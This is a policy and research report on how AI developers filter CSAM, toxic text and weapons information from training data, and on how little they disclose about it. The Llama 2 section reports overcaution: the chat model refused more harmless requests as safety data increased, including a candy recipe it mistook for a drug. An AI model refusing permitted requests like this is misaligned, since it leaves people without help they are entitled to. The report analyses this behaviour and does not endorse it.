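Amazon's disclosure reaches level 4 on the six-level scale but only partly meets level 3, because it describes the method without giving the threshold or naming the hashing tool. It also gives the share of the filter's detections that were correct, which developers rarely disclose. The share of abuse images that the filter caught is unknown. The 4,376 confirmed items all resembled images on a list, so the count doesn't measure how many new abuse images were in the same billions of files.

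### Statements by the other developers

Bloomberg put similar questions to four other companies in January 2026. The table compares their answers with Amazon's published figures.

| Developer | Searches training data for CSAM | What it reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, for known images and videos | 1,098,047 detections in 2025, 4,376 of them confirmed |
| Google | Yes | Potential CSAM; number not stated |
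| OpenAI | Yes | Potential CSAM; number not stated |
| Meta | Yes | Says it would report any it found; did not comment on whether it had found any |
| Anthropic | Yes | Nothing from its training data |

Anthropic's answer is hard to interpret. A company that trains mainly on text would have fewer images to match, and one that buys or selects its sources carefully might have little to find. A weak search would also produce no reports. No one can choose between these explanations unless Anthropic discloses how many images it scanned and against which hash lists.

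Google researchers trained the first version of the image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They audited the dataset and found pornography and racist slurs. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version of Imagen and that later versions used no LAION data.

NCMEC has given two different impressions of how much companies other than Amazon found. McNulty told Bloomberg that their AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes" and included details that the police could use. NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)* now says that, excluding Amazon's reports, it received more than 12,000 in 2025 of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. That is about 1% of Amazon's original total but nearly three times what Amazon eventually confirmed. NCMEC does not break the figure down by company or say how many reports it verified.

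None of the five companies reports an effect on capability. LAION says its deletions do not significantly affect the scale of its dataset, but it gives no comparison of models trained on the old and new versions. Hash matching probably has almost no effect on capability, since even Amazon's loose filter removed less than 0.06% of what it scanned. Separating depictions of children from adult content could reduce capability more, because it means removing large amounts of lawful material, and a generator trained without pictures of children would presumably be bad at drawing them.

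There is equally little evidence of a benefit from filtering. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM. But it also blocks exploitative prompts and responses in its consumer products, so the absence of known cases cannot be attributed to training-data filtering alone.

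## What outside audits and legal duties have made developers state

Bloomberg got comparable answers about CSAM by asking several companies similar questions. Stanford researchers and the European Commission have done the same for training data as a whole. The researchers publish a ranking, and the Commission can impose fines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpacexAI (formerly xAI) have all completed the Commission's form, and each confirms some kind of filtering. None states how much harmful material it removed or how that affected the model.

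### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an annual assessment of what developers disclose. The researchers score each company out of 100, awarding or withholding one point for each indicator. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

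Three indicators bear directly on filtering. A developer earns one point each for disclosing all the methods it uses to process acquired data, stating the main purpose of each method, and explaining how it carries out each one. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models includes example answers, which list removing CSAM imagery as a method, removing toxic data as a purpose, and matching hashes against NCMEC's database as a technique.

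Meta scored zero on all three. The assessors looked mainly at its documentation for Llama 4 and recorded "No information provided" each time. Meta earned 5 of the 20 points for training data, including one for the size of its dataset and one for naming its web crawler.

A zero here does not necessarily mean that a developer disclosed nothing. The first point requires all the methods, so a developer that describes its CSAM filter but leaves out deduplication scores the same as one that says nothing. A company could also earn all three points without giving a threshold or an error rate, and still reach only part of level 3 on the six-level scale. A level 4 disclosure would earn no points, because the indicator for dataset size covers only data used in training and explicitly excludes data that the developer acquired but did not use.

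The researchers also award a point if a financially independent third party has direct access to the training data, and Meta scored zero there too. This may be the most valuable point on the list for filtering, because an outsider with access to a company's corpus could check its filter instead of relying on a description of it. David Thiel could audit LAION-5B because anyone could download it.

### What the European Commission asks

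Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and covers open-weight models too. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty took effect. They must use the Commission's template, which has a section headed "Removal of illegal content" with a single box for a general description of the measures taken.

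The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the box is there because a model might otherwise reproduce illegal material and spread it at scale. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", so companies don't have to describe their methods in technical detail. A statement at level 1 may therefore be enough to fill the box.

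The question also covers only illegal content. That includes CSAM, but not most abusive language or most of the virology that a CBRN filter would remove, so a developer has no obligation to mention a weapons filter in this section. It could do so in an optional box for other information about data processing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta marked that box as not applicable, and Google and SpacexAI left it blank.

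The summary also covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, so a reader can't be sure that a listed measure is a pretraining filter unless the company specifies the stage.

### What the companies answered

The table compares five summaries from 2026: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Muse Spark, and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, since updated for Grok 4.6. The grades come from *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group. They apply to each summary as a whole, including its information on copyright and data sources.

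| Developer and model | Date of summary | Measures against illegal content | Harmful categories named | Transparency / usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | "May include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers | None | C+ / D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | None | C / D+ |
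| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | 2 July 2026 | Safety filtering, which "may involve" removing the categories named | Pornographic, violent, CSAM | C+ / C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 July 2026 | "Cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings"; unspecified "proactive measures" | None | C / D+ |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers | None | C / C |

None of the five mentions weapons information. Anthropic's omission is striking because its researchers have published an experiment on filtering that material. The summary does not show whether Claude Opus 5 was trained on data filtered the same way.

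Google is the only developer whose summary names kinds of harmful material. Its answer goes beyond the question, which covers illegal content, because it includes pornographic and violent content, much of which is legal. Google took the passage almost word for word from its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. But the model card states that Google's processing "involves" such filtering case by case, while the summary states only that it "may involve" it. Google publishes the model card voluntarily, whereas the law requires the summary and a company can be fined over it, so Google's lawyers may have preferred wording that stays true whether or not a given filter ran.

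AI Accountability Lab marked down OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) for the same defect, because it lists what OpenAI's measures may include, not what they do include. The later description for GPT-6 Astra is identical. The GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI, 2026) describes using safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content. The GPT-5.5 summary adds keyword rules and hash matching as possible methods, which is a small gain at level 3.

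SpacexAI's text closely resembles OpenAI's. Both companies say they apply "preprocessing and screening measures" to avoid or remove illegal content, and that they subject public datasets to "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". Two rivals are unlikely to have written the same sentences independently, so one probably adapted the other's text, or both worked from a common draft. The wording is therefore weak evidence of what either company does.

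SpacexAI doesn't include hash matching in its list or mention CSAM. On 7 August, five days before the current version, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had criticised it for not mentioning CSAM. Leaving out hash matching also matters for CSAM, although "filtering" could cover hash matching.

Meta and Anthropic both told Bloomberg reporters that they search for CSAM, but neither mentions it in the summary's section on illegal content, so Bloomberg learned more about this than the Commission did.

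### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the large developers mostly ignored the duty. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had not published meaningful summaries for their latest models. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* counted four providers that had published one, all with small or open-source models.

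The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, which evidently prompted developers to publish summaries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 on that market in April, but the first version of its summary is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been available since November. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and has since found 80. In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company it knew to have a summary, but its list now also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

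The lab believes another 46 models need a summary but don't have one. They include GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss, the open-weight model for which OpenAI says it reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. Some companies may be missing fewer summaries than the count suggests, because the Commission lets a company cover several models with one summary if the contents would be identical.

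Better summaries are possible. The lab gives its highest grades to Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while every company in the table gets a C or C+ for transparency. It attributes the low grades to companies "trying to box-tick their way out" of their obligations.

The Commission's AI Office can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is now investigating compliance. An investigation could force a company to replace "may include" with a list of what it did. It is unlikely to establish how well the filters worked, because the Commission has ruled out checking whether specific content went into a model. Even strict enforcement would therefore improve the descriptions but would not produce anything like the LAION-5B audit.

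### The Code of Practice and California's law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does cover weapons information. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with other parts of the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers severe risks from the most capable models, including CBRN risks. The chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety mitigation, alongside others such as teaching a model to refuse and monitoring its inputs and outputs. Signatories must choose suitable mitigations but do not have to filter their training data.

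Signatories of the Code describe their mitigations in reports to the AI Office. They don't have to publish these reports in full, so European officials may know more about some companies' CBRN filters than the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic confirm in their summaries that they have signed the Code, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have also signed it. Meta answers that it has not. SpacexAI also answers no, but the question concerns the Code's copyright commitments. The company signed only the safety chapter in 2025, under the name xAI.

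California's training-data law, AB 2013, is broader than the EU template in that its disclosure requirement isn't limited to illegal content. Since January 2026, developers that offer generative AI in the state have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or processed the datasets and for what purpose. This requirement covers CBRN filters. A full disclosure would reach level 2, since the purpose of a harm filter is to remove some category of harm. The law does not require developers to disclose how much they removed or what effect this had.

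xAI sued to block the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company considers the summary a forced disclosure of trade secrets, which would violate the Fifth Amendment, and compelled speech, which would violate the First. Sokhansanj describes the law as modest on its face and notes that California had not yet enforced it. The company has since published its summary for the EU, which suggests that it can describe its data in general terms without giving away anything it considers vital. The two laws do not ask for exactly the same information, however, and the Commission wrote its template with trade secrets in mind.

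### Reasons for saying little

EleutherAI attributed the companies' silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Security, a third possible reason, applies mainly to weapons information. Each reason justifies withholding different information.

The security argument against disclosing the details of a CBRN filter is that they can also be used to find dangerous documents. Anyone with the classifier could run it over a public web crawl and read what it flagged, and the list of search terms would be a shorter guide to the same material. LAION faced the same problem when it republished its cleaned list of links. Exact thresholds could also help someone write a document that gets past the filter.

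These are good reasons to withhold the word list, the classifier and its labelled examples, which all belong to level 3. They don't apply to the general design, since O'Brien and colleagues described their two-stage filter in detail. Nor do they apply to level 4, because knowing that a filter removed 0.5% of a corpus doesn't help anyone find a weapons protocol. At levels 5 and 6, a developer might want to withhold results for narrow topics, which could show an attacker what the model still knows. An overall biology score would reveal much less.

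The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for quality filters, because good ones help a company get a better model from the same amount of computation. Harm filters are harder to present as a competitive advantage, but they run in the same pipeline, so a detailed description of one may reveal something about the other. This justifies withholding some details at level 3. It could also justify withholding raw document counts at level 4, because a rival might use them to work out the size of the corpus. Developers could avoid that problem by reporting a percentage instead.

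At level 5, the commercial argument depends on which results a company would have to publish. Detailed results from large training runs could help a rival, but a single relative score like the one Chen and colleagues reported reveals little. Reflection published the number of tokens left after each of its quality filters, and Anthropic published the experiment by Chen and colleagues, so some companies evidently find the commercial risk acceptable. But Reflection is a smaller company trying to get developers to adopt an open-weight model, so it may gain more from openness than OpenAI would.

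Copyright holders care about which works a company used, and most facts about a filter don't identify any. Disclosures about sources are riskier, because a developer that published the number of documents it had removed from each website would confirm that it had copied those sites. Companies are cautious about sources even where the law requires information. The Commission's template includes a summary of the most important domain names, but the AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab contrasted this with a 2025 lawsuit in which Reddit accused Anthropic of scraping its users' comments.

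A detailed account of filtering could also expose a company to questions about copyright. Goldman reports in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, is irritated by what she calls a story OpenAI likes to tell, that the data is so vast no one could know what it contains. A company that scores every document for hazardous biology can evidently examine its corpus, so a copyright holder might ask why it did not look for protected works as well. That would be a reason to say little even at level 1, but it is a weak one now that the companies admit to filtering.

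Biderman and Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, argue that a developer could share how much effort it puts into filtering, how much material it removes and the aggregate effect without causing these harms. The arguments above largely support them. None of the three reasons justifies withholding a percentage at level 4 or an overall result at level 5, and a trend across model sizes at level 6 could be reported the same way. Their study is limited evidence for this, since a nonprofit that works with public data has no trade secrets to lose. A company that never ran the comparisons for levels 5 and 6 also has no results to report at those levels.

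Amazon's experience suggests that fear of bad publicity also deters disclosure. Reporting its CSAM detections did no obvious harm to its trade secrets, but it led to alarming headlines and a Senate inquiry. A developer that published the error rate of its CBRN filter would risk similar coverage, because every filter misses something. Saying that its measures "may include" classifiers currently risks only a C grade from the AI Accountability Lab.

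## Llama 2: Meta's decision not to remove toxic text

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it was unusually open about its decision not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. Llama 2 is a family of open-weight models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why Meta left toxic text in the data and estimates how much of it there was.

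### What Meta removed and what it kept

Touvron and colleagues excluded certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals and used no data from Meta's own users. They state that "no additional filtering was conducted on the datasets", and write in a caption that they "chose not to scrub toxic data from pretraining".

Llama 2 had no toxicity threshold, so even the most abusive pages in Meta's sources could go into training. Light filtering would still have deleted the pages that a classifier scored highest. Readers often mistake Meta's approach for light filtering, and Meta encourages this by saying elsewhere in the same chapter that it "refrained from aggressively filtering" the data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, similarly concludes that Meta appears to have done no toxicity filtering and to have dealt with toxic output at a later stage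 of training.

Meta did filter its data, although the survey *Understanding LLMs* (2024) concludes that it did no filtering at all. Meta excluded the sites with personal information, cleaned the data more thoroughly than it had for Llama 1, and gave extra weight to the most factual sources. Meta does not describe the cleaning, but the cleaning may also have removed some abuse, as Reflection's quality filters probably did, and left the corpus less toxic than the raw web.

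### Meta's reasons

Meta did not remove toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining data because it wanted the model to be usable for a wide range of tasks, such as classifying hate speech. A model that has rarely seen abuse may be bad at recognising it, which would make it less useful to people who moderate online forums. This is plausible, but Touvron and colleagues do not test it. Their capability benchmarks for the base models cover code, common sense, general knowledge, reading, mathematics and exam questions, but not hate-speech classification.

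Meta also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", which it says over-scrubbing sometimes causes. Gay teenagers discussing bullying on a web page, for example, may quote the insults and will name the group that the bullies target. A toxicity classifier may therefore give the page a high score even though nobody on it is being abusive. If a developer deletes many such pages, the model learns less from text by and about that group. Meta cites experiments by Welbl, Xu and their colleagues. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that these experiments found that filtering marginalises dialects and mentions of minority identities.

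Meta claims that an unfiltered base model generalises better during safety tuning and so needs fewer examples to become acceptably safe. It calls this an important reason for not removing toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining data. Because the toxic text remains, Meta says developers should deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning.

None of these reasons applies to weapons information, which Meta's decision also left in the corpus. Instructions for growing a pathogen do not help a model recognise hate speech, and deleting laboratory protocols does not remove a demographic group from the data. Meta dealt with weapons after pretraining. Its testers tried to get help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Meta says that what they found was marginal and that it mitigated it. Meta also tuned the chat models to avoid such topics, but it also released the base models,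 which had no safety tuning. Leaving weapons information in the corpus may have mattered little in 2023 if the models were as little help with weapons as Meta's tests suggest, but it would matter more for a stronger open-weight model.

### How much toxic text was in the corpus

Meta used a toxicity classifier to measure toxicity in the corpus, not to filter it. The classifier was HateBERT, a small language model specialised in abusive language. It was further trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups. Meta scored each line of the documents in a random 10% sample of the English text, then averaged the line scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, which Meta calls a small amount of toxicity.

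Averaging line scores can hide a lot of abuse in long documents. If 15 lines of a 40-line forum thread are abusive and score 0.95, and the other 25 score 0.02, the average is 0.37 and the thread counts as harmless. With those scores, a document reaches 0.5 only if more than half of its lines are abusive. A single threat on a 200-line page would leave the page's average at about 0.02. Menus, dates and other short lines on web pages rarely score as toxic, so they lower the average further. Counting the documents with at least one high-scoring line would have shown much better how often abuse appeared in the training data.

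Scoring lines separately also removes context, such as an earlier paragraph that may make a sarcastic sentence hateful or a later sentence that may make a quoted slur harmless. ToxiGen covers hostility towards minorities, so a classifier trained on it may miss violent threats, pornography or insults that don't target a group.

Meta gives no error rates for the classifier, so some of the flagged documents may have been harmless. False alarms can make up at most 0.2% of the sample, below the 1% rate in the invented example earlier. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, about half of the flagged documents were harmless.

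If the flagged 0.2% of documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens. They were probably shorter than average, since a short abusive post can reach a high average toxicity score more easily than a long thread can.

The estimate bears on Meta's worry about erasure. Filtering with Meta's classifier at a threshold of 0.5 would have left 99.8% of the documents. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), one of the studies Meta cites, tested three thresholds that left 85%, 57% and 22%. The two studies used different classifiers, so their thresholds are not comparable, but deleting one document in 500 is unlikely to count as over-scrubbing.

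Such a filter could still have harmed small groups. Meta counted how often documents mention various identities and found that 6.67% contain at least one term for a sexual orientation. Even if every flagged document were one of these, the filter would have deleted only 3% of them. But the word "transgender" appears in only about 0.25% of all documents. The flagged set is almost that large, so in the worst case the filter could have removed most of the documents that use the word. Meta had the data to count how many flagged documents mention each group, but it published no such count.

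Despite its faults, the measurement lets outsiders estimate how much text a particular filter would have removed. OpenAI and Reflection, which did filter harmful material, have published no comparable figure.

### Toxic output from the base models

Meta also tested the base models' output by giving each one prompts from the ToxiGen dataset and using a second classifier to judge what it wrote. The prompts are about minorities and some are already toxic, so the models produced toxic text far more often than they would in ordinary use. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the classifier judged toxic, with model sizes in brackets where they differ from Llama 2's. MPT and Falcon were open-weight models from other developers.

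| Base models | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.25 | 26.10 | 21.19 | 24.60 |
| Llama 1 | 23.00 | 23.08 | 22.57 (33B) | 21.77 (65B) |
| MPT | 22.32 | – | 22.61 (30B) | – |
| Falcon | 14.53 | – | 23.44 (40B) | – |

These rates follow no clear trend with model size. Llama 2's rate rises, falls and rises again as the models get larger. Llama 1's rate hardly changes and is lowest for the largest model. Falcon's rate is almost nine points higher for the larger model than for the smaller one, while MPT's stays about the same. Meta reports one rate for each model without a margin of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

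Touvron and colleagues suggest that the 13B and 70B models are more toxic than their Llama 1 counterparts because they were trained on more data or a different mix of data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because all four sizes of Llama 2 were trained on 2 trillion tokens of the new mix, and toxicity fell at 7B and 34B.

The Llama 2 paper also speculates that the model does no better than others on toxicity because Meta did not filter the data aggressively. The results give this little support. Llama 2's 7B and 34B models have lower toxicity rates than every other model in the table except the smaller Falcon. Even a consistent gap between the model families would be weak evidence, because they also differ in other aspects of their data and training.

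A filtered control would have been much better evidence, and Meta could have trained a small one. Pretraining the 7B model took 184,320 hours of processor time out of 3.3 million for all four sizes, so training a second 7B model on filtered data would have added less than 6% to the total. The 34B model took more than five times as much processor time as the 7B model, and Meta then held it back because it had not had time to test its safety sufficiently. Comparing two 7B models would have replaced the speculation with a level 5 result on the six-level scale, though it would not have shown what filtering does at 70B.

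Toxicity also varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. The 70B model's output was toxic for 32.9% of prompts about Mexicans and 16.9% of prompts about people with physical disabilities. For Llama 1's largest model, the figures were 31.6% and 14.9%. The gap could come from hostility in web text or from more provocative prompts about some groups. A controlled comparison would need to report results by group, because a filter might reduce toxic output about one group but not another.

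### The claim about fewer safety examples

Meta makes its claim about safety tuning twice. The first time, it cites Welbl, Xu and a third group, Korbak and colleagues. The second time, it says it observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data "required fewer examples to achieve reasonable safety-alignment". To observe this, Meta would have had to tune at least two base models, one trained on more heavily filtered data than the other, and compare how many examples each needed. Neither the paper's safety chapter nor that chapter's appendix contains such a comparison.

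The nearest thing to a test of filtering is an experiment on the amount of safety data. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of Llama 2 on about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores improved greatly as they added more, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. In one example, the model refused to write offensive jokes for a comedy roast only once they had used half of the safety data. All six versions started from a Llama 2 base model, so the experiment cannot show whether a filtered model would have needed more or fewer safety examples.

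Meta also reports that the model learned quickly from safe answers written by people. Meta collected a few thousand of these before switching to reinforcement learning. The quick learning is consistent with the claim, but a filtered model might have learned just as quickly.

With more safety data, the chat model refused more harmless requests. The refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% on a set of 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, but only from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts. In one case, the model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it mistook it for the drug. If the claim is true and a base model trained on toxic text needs less safety data, it might refuse fewer of these requests, which would be an advantage of leaving the text in.

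Other writers have since repeated the claim as if it were an established finding. *Understanding LLMs* introduces it with the words "observations indicate" but cites only Meta's paper, so it adds no new evidence.

The finished chat models provide the best evidence for Meta's decision. After post-training, their rate of toxic outputs on ToxiGen fell to between 0.00% and 0.02%, depending on model size. ChatGPT scored 0.20%, and the tuned versions of the smaller Falcon and MPT models scored 7.89% and 16.33%. A pretraining filter could hardly have improved Llama 2-Chat's results, so Meta did not need one to do well on this test.

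However, the test is easy, and Touvron and colleagues warn that such benchmarks may not cover prompts designed to provoke a model. Human raters found that the 34B chat model still broke the safety rules in roughly 4% of its answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Post-training also protects only those who use the chat version. Anyone can download a base model and build a product on it without safety tuning, and Meta could only advise against this.

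### The change of policy in Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta began to filter out harmful sites for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filters that remove websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, domains ranked as harmful under various Meta safety standards, and domains known for adult content. Meta also counts "dirty words" to catch adult sites that are not on its blocklists. For languages other than English, Meta says it uses similar filters against unsafe content and personal information.

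This statement meets level 2 and part of level 3. Meta does not publish the safety standards, the blocklists or the number of dirty words a page may contain. It does not say how much it removed or how this affected the model.

Filtering by web address also differs from scoring each document for toxicity. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) counts Llama 3 among the corpora filtered by web address. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) lists Llama 3 under safety policies, separately from models such as Google's Gemma, whose developers used toxicity classifiers. A domain filter removes a forum devoted to racist abuse but leaves racist comments under a newspaper article. It may also remove harmless pages on a listed site.

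Llama 3's filters could therefore be compatible with the reasons Meta gave in 2023, though Meta does not make this argument itself. Enough abuse would remain on ordinary sites for the model to learn to recognise it, and a list of domains is less likely than a classifier to penalise every mention of a minority. The word count is riskier, because pages on sexual health or gay life may contain many of the same words as pornography.

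Meta says that Llama 3 strikes a much better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than Llama 2. This doesn't show that the filters helped, because Meta also trained the largest Llama 3 model with almost 50 times as much computation as the largest Llama 2, on about eight times as much text, and used a different post-training method.

Meta did have a way to study the removed text with a fraction of the compute of a full training run. To judge a small dataset, it takes an 8B model halfway through pretraining and trains it on 40 billion more tokens, giving the new dataset 30% of the weight and reducing the learning rate to zero. Meta could have tested text from the excluded domains in the same way, using benchmarks to check whether that text contributed anything useful and ToxiGen to check whether it made the model more abusive.

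Results from a small model might not have carried over to a large one. When Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining, its 8B model's scores on them improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the improvement for the 405B model from the same family was negligible. Mathematics problems are very different from toxic text, but this example shows that a change to the data can affect a small model much more than a large one.

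For Llama 4, Meta disclosed much less about filtering. Its announcement of the models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), has one sentence on the subject, in which Meta says it uses "data filtering in combination with other data mitigations" to safeguard them. This disclosure is level 1 because it names no category of harmful material.

The training data had become more varied by Llama 4, whose mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens included images and video. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation not published by Meta, reports that Meta also used public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with its AI assistant. Meta had kept all such data out of Llama 2. Social media posts can contain the kinds of abuse, private details and coded language that are hardest to filter, so an explanation of how Meta filtered them would have been useful.

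| Model | What Meta says it removed | Method | Amount removed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Sites with much personal information; no toxic text | Excluding certain sites | Not stated | Wider use, avoiding demographic erasure, fewer safety examples |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | Harmful and adult domains; sites with much personal information | Domain filters, "dirty word" counts | Not stated | None in the account of the training data |
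| Llama 4, April 2025 | Not stated | "Data filtering" | Not stated | To "safeguard models" |

Meta does not explain the change of policy in either place. Its description of Llama 3's filters does not mention that it had argued against filtering a year earlier, and the Llama 4 announcement does not return to the subject. The EU summary for Muse Spark, Llama's successor, does not name any category of harmful material.

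Several explanations are possible. Meta signed the Safety by Design commitments in April 2024, the month it released the first Llama 3 models, but those commitments concern child sexual abuse material, not toxic text in general. With 15 trillion tokens to train on, Meta may have cared less about losing some of them. It may also have decided that the model could learn nothing from whole sites devoted to abuse or pornography that it could not learn elsewhere. Or it may have found that an unfiltered base model is no easier to make safe. That finding would contradict the reason Meta had called important for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's data, and it would be useful to other developers of open-weight models.

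## Controlled experiments on removing toxic and explicit material

Meta published no experiment to support its three reasons for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's data: better detection of hate speech, no erasure of minorities, and safety tuning that needs fewer examples. Other researchers have made the level 5 comparison that the model cards lack, training otherwise similar models on data with more or less harmful material. Several of these researchers work for developers, including DeepMind and Google, but they ran their comparisons on small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters for language models and 3.6 billion for image generators. The experiments from 2021 to 2023 are dated, because models, corpora and classifiers have all changed a great deal since then.

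### How much filtering reduces toxic output

In 2021, DeepMind ran the most direct test of a toxicity filter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Johannes Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a public corpus of web pages already filtered with a list of vulgar words and slurs. They also trained the same model on three smaller versions of C4, each made by deleting every document that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. All the models had the same number of training steps.

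Each model wrote 25 short passages for every prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Training data | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 16 | 44 | 87 |
| C4, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| C4, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 11 | 20 | 56 |
| C4, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 4 | 17 | 41 |
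| C4, with output screening | 100% | 1 | 5 | 31 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, and the mildest filter achieved more than half of the reduction. But screening the unfiltered model's output with a second classifier worked better than any of the training filters alone. The model wrote up to four versions of each passage, and the program returned the first one that the classifier rated harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. Combining screening with the strictest training filter lowered the figure for toxic prompts to 8%. However, users of an open-weight model can leave out the screening.

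DeepMind used Perspective API both to filter the training data and to score the models' output, which probably makes the filters look more effective than they are. Human raters confirmed that the treated models were less toxic on average. After strong detoxification, however, the raters often disagreed with the classifier about the passages it still scored as toxic, so further gains on the automatic test may reflect little real reduction in toxicity.

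The filters were also very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher, so the mildest filter deleted about 25 times as many documents as a threshold of 0.5 would have. Welbl and colleagues report that reducing toxicity made the model worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups. This is evidence against deleting 15% or more of a corpus, but not against using a much lighter filter.

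### Recognising abuse

Two experiments support Meta's claim that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues, some of them at Google, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering reduced toxic output. But it also made the models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas, according to the summary by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. (This is a Harvard group, not the one behind the WMDP benchmark.)

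Li and colleagues instead added toxic text to a clean corpus. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan text across versions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it was at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. A moderate amount also improved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This gain may come partly from the extra training, since the model with the most 4chan text was trained on 25.7 billion tokens and the one with none on 20.1 billion.

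The researchers also tested how well the models represented toxicity internally. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether the text it is processing is toxic. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. More notably, the model trained with 4chan text had more attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, whose activations predicted toxicity very accurately.

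These results come from tests with much more toxic text than Meta was considering. The smallest addition Li and colleagues tested was 5%, about 25 times the share of toxic documents Meta measured in its own corpus. Nobody has shown that a model trained with 0.2% toxic text detects hate speech better than one trained with none.

### Text by and about minorities

Meta's worry about erasure rests partly on *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). Xu and colleagues took GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with about 350 million parameters, and applied four methods of making its output less toxic after pretraining, without filtering the pretraining data. They then compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on different groups of harmless tweets.

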